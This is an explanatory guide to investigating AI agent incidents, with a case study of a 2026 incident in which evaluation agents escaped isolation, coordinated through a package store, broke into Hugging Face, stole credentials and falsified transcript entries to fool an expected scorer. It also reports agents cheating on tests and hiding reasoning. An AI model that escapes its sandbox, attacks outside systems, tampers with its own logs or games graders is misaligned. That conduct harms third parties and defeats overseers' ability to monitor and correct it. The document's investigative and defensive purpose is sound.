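# Training People to Investigate AI Agent Incidents

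## What an AI agent incident is and what its investigators do

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command shell or a web browser, that it uses to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. Companies use agents to write software, compile research and make purchases. An agent incident is an event in which an agent's actions directly or indirectly cause harm. For example, an agent might delete a customer database, break into a computer system or send private files to a stranger. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, for example because an engineer caught a delete command before it ran.

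An investigator finds out what happened in an incident and why. Similar jobs exist in older fields, such as accident investigation in aviation and incident response in computer security. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI, an AI developer, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is one heavily documented case. To investigate such an event, a person needs to know how an agent works, what records it leaves, which events the law requires to be reported, and how soon.

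### The parts of an agent and the records it leaves

The model in an agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot delete a file or open a web page without ordinary program code around it, which developers call scaffolding. If a user asks an agent to clear old invoices out of a folder, the scaffolding sends the model this request together with the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the developer attaches to every use. The model writes a command to list the folder's contents. The scaffolding runs the command and returns the list to the model, which writes the next command. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. The agent's tools are the things the scaffolding can operate for the model, such as a shell, a browser, an email account or a bank account. Permissions determine what each tool can do, for instance whether the shell can change only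 the invoice folder or can erase the whole disk.

A failure can start in any of these parts, and the results may look alike from the outside. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never sees all the error messages in the terminal. The user would probably blame the model, but the fault is in the scaffolding. In another example, an agent with remote login access to a user's machine made changes that left the computer unusable. In that case, the agent's permissions are an obvious thing to check.

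The main record of a run is the transcript, which shows step by step what the model received, wrote and did. It often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Tool-call logs contain each request to a tool, the response and any errors. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers log the inputs and outputs of every component separately, with timestamps and identifiers, so that an investigator can distinguish the model's request from what the scaffolding did with it.

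An investigator can draw hypotheses from the chain of thought, the most tempting of these records to rely on, but has to confirm them with other evidence. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on code. But Ezell and colleagues also warn that written reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind the action, and they cite research in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

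Investigators usually need records from outside the agent. Network logs list which machines connected to which, and when. Cloud logs list what each account did, such as creating a server or deleting a storage volume. These systems record an action regardless of what the model wrote about it. If a cloud log shows a deletion that isn't in the transcript, either the transcript is incomplete or somebody else made the deletion, and the investigator has to follow up both possibilities.

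Records also expire, so one of the first things an investigator does is ask for the logs to be preserved. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A harm discovered six weeks later may therefore have no transcript. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signs of a single incident may also be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, none of which sees all of them.

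### Incidents, near misses and reporting deadlines

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines it as an event, or series of events, in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm because of how people built or used it, or because it malfunctioned. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human and other protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Two of its clarifications matter for agents. Financial loss to an organisation counts as harm to property, so an agent that wipes a company's database has caused an incident even if nobody is hurt. The definition also covers harm that arises from several AI systems interacting.

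Near misses fall outside this definition. Perset and Aranda class them as "AI hazards", events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) kept both definitions when they drew up 29 criteria for incident reports in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "near harm" as an incident, so its counts are not directly comparable with counts that exclude near misses.

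Legislators have mostly avoided the general term and written narrower ones. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident", and California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, defines a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues set the definitions side by side, and the main differences are these:

| Term | Harm that brings an event within it | Near misses | Deadline for reporting |
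|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Separate category (AI hazard) | None, since the OECD definition is not a law |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Outside the definition | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
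| SB 53: critical safety incident | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk | Inside the definition only where a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

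If an agent wipes a company's database, that is an incident under the OECD definition. Under the EU definition, it is a serious incident only if the harm to property is serious, and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. It would almost certainly not count under California's SB 53. If an agent instead deceives its developer to evade monitoring and no harm follows, this falls outside the EU definition, but SB 53 may require a report. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, adopts California's definition.

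The kind of harm determines which EU deadline applies, so an investigator has to form a view of the harm before the facts are established. Two days is enough to secure logs and confirm that an AI system was involved, but probably not to explain a long run by several agents. Regulators may still want an explanation. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models included a request for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and an analysis of root causes. The definitions also don't specify where one incident ends and another begins. Sidhu and colleagues find no settled answer on whether a fault in one model that damages forty companies counts as one incident or forty.

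### How incidents come to light

Automated monitors detect a large share of incidents, because AI systems handle more material than any human staff could read. Providers typically run fast filters over a system's inputs and outputs, slower and more thorough classifiers over whatever the filters flag, and periodic checks over stored logs.

People still catch many incidents that monitors miss. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common in generative AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

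Part of the explanation is that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. Another part may persist as the services mature. A monitor can easily detect a slow or missing answer, but a wrong answer delivered promptly looks normal, and users often noticed those. The figures come from one company and describe failures of cloud services, so 38.3% is not an estimate of the share of agent incidents that people will find. But wrong answers are hard to detect with agents too, because an agent that efficiently completes the wrong task may not set off any technical alarm.

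Near misses are even harder to collect. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields gather them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Approving, triaging and investigating

An overseer is anyone who watches, approves, stops or reviews what an agent does. The word covers at least three jobs, which require different skills.

Someone who approves an agent's actions live works at the agent's pace. The agent proposes to run a command or send a payment, then waits. The approver sees one step, often without much of what led to it, and has to predict what it will do on that system. The approver also has to read the two-hundredth request as carefully as the first, even though all the earlier ones were harmless. The obvious danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

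Triage begins with an alert. The person on duty decides whether it is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it, usually on partial information and with more alerts waiting. This takes a good sense of what normal activity looks like, and a knowledge of the organisation. Mistakes in routing are expensive: Chen and colleagues found that many of the generative AI incidents had to move from one team to another, and that they took longer to bring under control than incidents in other services, at 1.12 time units on average against 0.65. (Microsoft's policy kept the real durations out of print.)

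Investigators start work after the incident is over, when they can no longer prevent it but have more time and more of the record than were available during it. They read long transcripts, match them against logs from other systems, and keep several explanations open until the evidence distinguishes between them. They look for contributing factors, the conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. Many of these are human decisions, so investigators may need records of who approved the agent's permissions, or of what changed after deployment, as much as they need the transcript.

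In a small company one person may do all of this, but a quick and reliable approver will not necessarily make a good investigator, because the approver never has to build an account of a whole run. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, similarly distinguishes people who oversee a system as it runs from those, such as auditors, who do not. Participants suggested that the two groups need different tools, but most of what they said about attention, workload and bias concerned the first group.

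### Four conditions for effective oversight

The Dagstuhl participants also agreed on four conditions that determine whether an overseer is effective. The list goes back to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), which claims that an overseer is effective if and only if all four hold.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) specifies as knowing the system, its present state, the possible interventions and their consequences. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does in ways that matter. Self-control is the ability to act autonomously and stay focused on the task. Fitting intentions are the right aims for the role. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an overseer who has the other three but is ineffective because they will not make the effort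 to deal with a risk. How much access or power is enough depends on the setting.

The seminar defined oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically while a system runs, so its conditions have to be adapted for investigators. Epistemic access means getting the logs and being able to read them. Causal power means being able to have evidence preserved, obtain records from a supplier and make sure somebody acts on the findings, rather than being able to stop the agent. Self-control includes resisting pressure for a quick answer, and fitting intentions include wanting to find the cause even when it embarrasses one's employer. That last condition matters because, as Ezell and colleagues observe, developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders.

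Training can improve an investigator's epistemic access most and self-control somewhat, but it cannot give them the authority to demand a log. If Sterz and colleagues are right that all four conditions are necessary, a well-trained investigator without that authority is still ineffective.

### What EU law requires of overseers

Articles 4, 14 and 26 of the AI Act deal with staff competence. Article 4 is about general AI literacy and applies to companies that provide or deploy AI systems. Articles 14 and 26 concern human oversight of high-risk systems. In a summary for the Dagstuhl seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that the provider (the developer) must determine suitable oversight measures, and that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These people oversee the system while it is in use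 and must be able to intervene, for example by stopping it or overriding its output. The oversight duty therefore covers the person who approves actions live, but not the person who reconstructs the event afterwards.

Much of this is not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the sections of the Act that contain Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by product-safety law, such as those in medical devices. Article 4 already applies, but in a weaker form. It used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without having to guarantee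 any particular level in any individual. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), businesses are still expected to have a literate workforce but face less legal risk.

It is hard to say which providers, if any, must report incidents under Article 73 of the Act before December 2027. The postponement covers only Chapter III, and Article 73, which sets reporting deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days, is outside it. But Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that power most agents, have a separate duty under Article 55, which is also outside the postponed chapter. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft of its guidance on Article 73, refers to this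 article, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body.

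## How the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was investigated

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got past those controls from 8 July, exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, and found Hugging Face login credentials left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they took credentials, copied four private code repositories and read private datasets related to the test. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and OpenAI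 had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day.

Three groups investigated the incident: Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a team of three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. Each group ran into delays or made mistakes. Training can fix only a lack of skill, so for each delay or mistake it matters whether the investigators lacked skill or instead lacked information, authority, or time to read a thousand very long transcripts.

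### How Hugging Face reconstructed the break-in

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security logs, and this system flagged the break-in by correlating several signals. The company then ran AI agents over the intruder's action log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), these agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity, all in hours instead of the days this usually takes. The time saving is the company's own estimate, and the company reports no comparison with the same work done by hand.

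Hugging Face first sent the material to leading commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked it, because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or a victim submits it. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost. Its staff had the skill and the logs but lacked something closest to authority, because they had no way to show an automated filter that they were the victims. The company now advises others to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an incident.

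In late July Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline, whose summary Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Much of the evidence came from a server outside Hugging Face that the agents had used to run their campaign. Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while shutting down the intrusion. They matched the logged commands against records from their own platform and used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted. They recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters.

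An investigator who gave each cluster one minute would need more than a hundred hours. The activity was also very uneven, with 7,677 actions, over 40% of the total, on Saturday 11 July alone, according to a chart in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

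The figure of 17,600 counts the actions that Hugging Face could recover. In its first disclosure, the company reported tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face also had to correct its account of how long the attack lasted. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only about two and a half of those days.

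Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it didn't know which model had powered the attack. It seems to have lacked the information, since the records of the test were at OpenAI. But by 20 July its evidence also included the network name of OpenAI's package store. The published accounts don't show when Hugging Face's investigators found that name or whether they recognised it, so they may also have missed a clue.

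Hugging Face has not published how long it took a person to respond to the first signals. The agents spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the original alert was slow. According to SANS's *SEC536*, a security-training course that retells the case, the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure during the clean-up.

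### OpenAI's decision points

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July. According to its later reconstruction, an agent left the first message for other agents in the package store on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. OpenAI does not say whom that team told.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

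The responders traced the alert to its source correctly but misjudged its urgency. They may have dismissed the suspicious traffic because it came from a test of hacking ability, where hacking is expected. They may also have lacked information. Agents had created two administrator accounts on the package store the evening before, and OpenAI does not report that anyone found them that day. The responders may also have lacked the authority to stop the test, because OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or terminate an activity. However, the staff advised that a stop was unnecessary, not that they wanted one and couldn't order it. OpenAI doesn't say why they gave this advice, so the reason for the mistake can't be determined from its account.

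The agents' activity crashed the package store late on 4 July. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes that showed an administrator-level compromise. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt store running by early on 6 July, and that day OpenAI reported the flaw behind the compromise to the software's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

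The responders fixed the compromised server competently, but they left open the question of why agents that were supposed to be isolated were cooperating. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware at that time of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Yet its responders had linked the June alert to a message board eight days earlier. The leaders therefore lacked information that others in the company had, which is a failure of escalation. The evidence doesn't show whether they would have had the skill to recognise its importance. OpenAI now says that recognising such behaviour can require specialists in alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), safety and model training as well as security.

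OpenAI reports no alert for the next eleven days, which included the whole attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The responders' main problem at this stage was a lack of information. OpenAI had automated monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it used them mostly on its internal coding agents, not on research workloads like these. It claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is hard to assess because OpenAI expanded those monitors after it knew what this incident looked like.

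OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was affected. Hugging Face had already announced that its attacker was a system of autonomous agents, apparently built on a security research tool. OpenAI had cleaned up after agents in a security test less than two weeks earlier. Someone who knew both facts might have suspected a connection, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone did.

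The alert that led to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual activity by the package store's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 secrets from a store of credentials, including some for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not break down the delay. Responders first had to connect the alert to ExploitGym, which takes information and skill, but they may also have lacked a quick way to act. The company is now building tools to halt evaluations by type across all its systems. By default, teams paged about a severe alert are also now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule partly replaces individual judgement, and would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June if that day's alert had counted as severe.

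Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. The same day, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account where the agents had stored material, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigators had found that they were stolen. It had also come across the outside account and the name of OpenAI's package store. Willison's favourite detail of the timeline is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for credentials to be revoked.

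Neither company had been able to solve the case from its own records. They found the match through the kind of notice any responder might give the owner of a stolen password. This shows why an investigator should contact affected parties early, with specific identifiers to compare.

Some information was still missing after the match. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models, but they then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

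### Six days on site for METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI brought in three outside investigators while its own investigation was still under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at its offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI, including how the agents reasoned, how they worked together and whether they concealed what they did. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

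The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Three people could not read that much, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The analysis used roughly $400,000 in API credits (prepaid units for running a model), which OpenAI supplied free. Safety filters obstructed the work at first, as they had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI switched them off for the team.

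#### Incomplete evidence

The first visit began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. When the team asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and the full board. The full board arrived late on the last day and contained 1.2 million entries, because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is a natural way to start but tends to miss agents that helped with the project without interacting with Hugging Face themselves.

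On the second visit, the team tested how much activity was missing from the transcripts by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the team could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

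It then invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some duplicates of earlier ones, chosen by a simple search for contact with the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. The team estimates that its final set covers a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

The early gaps arose because the team lacked information and had limited authority to get it. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. It took skill to design the check that exposed the gap. Before the second visit, the investigators had told OpenAI they were willing to use the existing data if the report described its limits. OpenAI had agreed, because assembling everything the investigators wanted would take much longer. If they had published then, the report would have been based on less than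 a third of the evidence.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The team estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, such as when it asked its computer for the date. To test this method, the team hid known times and tried to predict them. The median error was 12 seconds over about 139,000 cases, but estimates could be much worse where clock readings were sparse, and the largest error was about nine hours. Such errors can make it hard to tell which agent did something first. For example, three agents seem to have altered their transcripts before the agent whose method the others adopted, but the investigators warn that timestamp errors may explain this apparent order.

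#### What the investigators got wrong

During the first two visits, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a name that appeared often in the messages, was a stage of one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that organised much of the others' work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The investigators had only about 30% of the activity to examine, which gave them little context to correct the mistake. The report doesn't say how they eventually discovered it.

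Other errors came from the AI analysts. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the team took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

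GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught one. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the team could check only parts of them. The team believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that a manual investigation would have been completely infeasible in the days available. The underlying cause of the mistakes was therefore the volume of material, which forced the team to rely on analysts with worse judgement than its own. Better instructions helped somewhat, so skill in directing and checking AI analysis also mattered.

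#### Altered transcripts

Agents had tampered with their own transcripts, which was the most serious thing the team missed at first. An AI search for deception did not detect the tampering, but the investigators found examples while following up its results and then ran a search specifically for tampering. That search found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified a tool call by showing a command that never ran or a result that no command had produced. It missed some cases, including tampering by the agent that had founded the message board, so 7% is probably an underestimate.

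According to their written reasoning, the agents falsified calls because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. All the falsified calls that the team found were small, obvious experiments, and it found no sign that an agent had managed to erase an earlier entry. The team can't rule out subtler tampering.

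OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave the outside team. These statements could both be true if they refer to different logs, or if OpenAI means only that no agent rewrote a stored record, but neither report explains the difference. The outside team had enough skill to suspect that a transcript had been altered, but its authority to verify this was limited because it had no direct access to network logs or other records from outside the agents.

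#### Unexplained events and a disputed motive

At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The attack lost momentum after that. The investigators think that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was and did not examine how those transcripts end. OpenAI's table of key events does not include the stoppage. The published record therefore does not explain one of the main reasons the damage was not worse. This gap may exist because the team had only two days with the fuller set of transcripts, or because only OpenAI had the necessary information.

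The accounts also disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred from logs of the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the motive similarly. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning and messages, found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents' main aim at Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked so that they could make their answers look legitimate.

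The outside team's version is better supported because it draws on the agents' messages to one another as well as their chains of thought, though AI analysts selected many of the passages. The two versions also call for different remedies. Hiding the solutions better would help if the agents wanted them, but it would have done little to stop agents that could already produce the answers. Hugging Face's investigators had presented their version as an inference, and they could hardly have done better without access to the agents' reasoning.

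### The dispute over independence

OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation, and critics argue that this undermines it. In commentary reported by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena objected that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. It left out the signs in May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the quality of OpenAI's response, and how the behaviour arose in training. The last omission made the investigation incomplete by METR's own standard. METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents shortly before, and according to The Decoder, one of its central questions was how an agent's motives arose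 from training and deployment.

The team also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had locked the model away after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team saw only one transcript from before the package store was rebuilt on 6 July. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report omits the prompt that the agents received, and the company did not respond to a question about this. The outside team partly fills that gap by reporting that the agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

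OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the team's report except a general description of the scope and terms. The team's private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed thirty, citing protection of its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, apart from places marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that they knew their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

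In the arrangement's favour, OpenAI had no evident obligation to let anyone in, yet it supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, made staff available during a busy period and twice extended the visit. METR took no payment beyond the API credits. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". The repeated visits are good evidence of cooperation, but they also support the critics' case, because each new batch of data changed the findings substantially and OpenAI decided each time whether the team would get it.

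The terms weaken some parts of the record more than others. Readers can judge the outside report's account of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, because it states how much evidence was missing and how the investigators measured the gap. No independent investigator has reported on the advice of 27 June, the restart on 7 July or the five and a half hours on 19 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the decisions from which a trainee responder could learn most. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it has not published their work.

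## How investigators reconstruct events and find causes

Investigators of agent incidents secure the records, work out what happened and in what order, and then look for causes. The first two tasks are close to ordinary computer forensics. The search for causes is less familiar because investigators have to explain why a model chose an action. They can often test an explanation by running the same model again.

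### The steps of an investigation

Besides logs, an investigator needs the exact model version, the system prompt, the settings that control the randomness of the model's output, and the state of each tool before and after the event to rerun an incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep all of these, with a change log for every version. Much of this material has to be recorded before anything goes wrong. In abstracts for a workshop on AI incidents, collected in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warned that forensics fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured beforehand, and James Perry of CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, is working on a reporting framework that would require participants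 to keep detailed records of agent mishaps, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

Once the evidence is safe, the investigator merges the logs into a single timeline, converting all timestamps to one standard, usually UTC, and matching entries by shared identifiers such as request numbers. If the entries for one action differ, the difference often helps locate the faulty part. Where a record is missing, the investigator should mark a gap in the timeline rather than guess what happened.

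The investigator next marks where the agent departed from its task by comparing its actions with the user's request, the system prompt and any changes to instructions or permissions during the run. The departure usually comes before the harm. An agent that deletes the wrong database at step 14 may have chosen it at step 6, and the steps in between will look like competent work towards the wrong goal.

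A transcript already reads like an explanation of what happened, so it helps to write down several possible explanations before testing any of them, and to note what else should be true if each one is right. For instance, if a malicious web page hijacked the agent, the page's text should appear in the model's input before the agent's behaviour changed.

Investigators can rule out some explanations by checking them against the logs, but they need experiments to test others. In a replay, the investigator runs the same model with the same inputs in an isolated copy of the system to see whether the failure recurs, then changes one input at a time to see which inputs matter. Investigators can also compare failed and successful runs of the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to compare the runs step by step and look for the point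 where the actions or the reasoning diverge.

Such comparisons can overturn an obvious explanation. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a coding agent that failed after upgrading a software library without being asked, which changed how an application handled two web requests. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade but passed because it compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed the change. The upgrade alone therefore does not explain the failure, since the first agent also did not make that check.

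In their written findings, investigators should give the evidence for each claim and say how confident they are in it. Sidhu and colleagues describe an existing taxonomy of AI failures in which analysts mark each label as "known" or "potential". Investigators may want more than two levels, but even two help keep readers from mistaking a plausible guess for a fact.

### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

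Investigators can use a framework by Ezell and colleagues as a checklist when forming explanations. It sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are the immediate causes, and they result from the other two.

System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include false or poisoned training data, human feedback that rewards the wrong behaviour, side effects of the training method, a badly written system prompt and faulty scaffolding. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Causes in training are harder to establish. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could only hypothesise that several changes had combined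 to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial.

Contextual factors are features of the particular task and setting. The instructions may be vague or contradictory, or the agent may have too little time or money for the task. A tool may be unavailable, broken, insecure or more powerful than the task requires. Information may be missing, out of date or planted by an attacker.

Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs, and the framework sorts them by four functions. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. The agent fails at observation if it overlooks part of the existing code and builds a duplicate, and at understanding if it doesn't grasp that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly. It fails at decision-making if it writes its own form for card details when the payment company supplies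 a safer one, and at action execution if it leaves out error handling. The labels describe observable behaviour and do not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

The framework also specifies which records can help to test each kind of cause:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs, system artefacts such as code | Yes | No | No |
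| User's prompts, outside information such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Tool details: version, permitted actions, instructions, access requirements, stored user data, state, errors | No | Yes | No |
| Chain of thought, model's responses and actions, timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version and settings, access to the model and system (mainly for replays) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

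The last column is too strict, because the user's prompts and the outside information matter for cognitive errors too. Without them, the evidence for a cognitive error would come almost entirely from the model's output and replays. For example, an investigator can hardly show that an agent misread a request without having the request.

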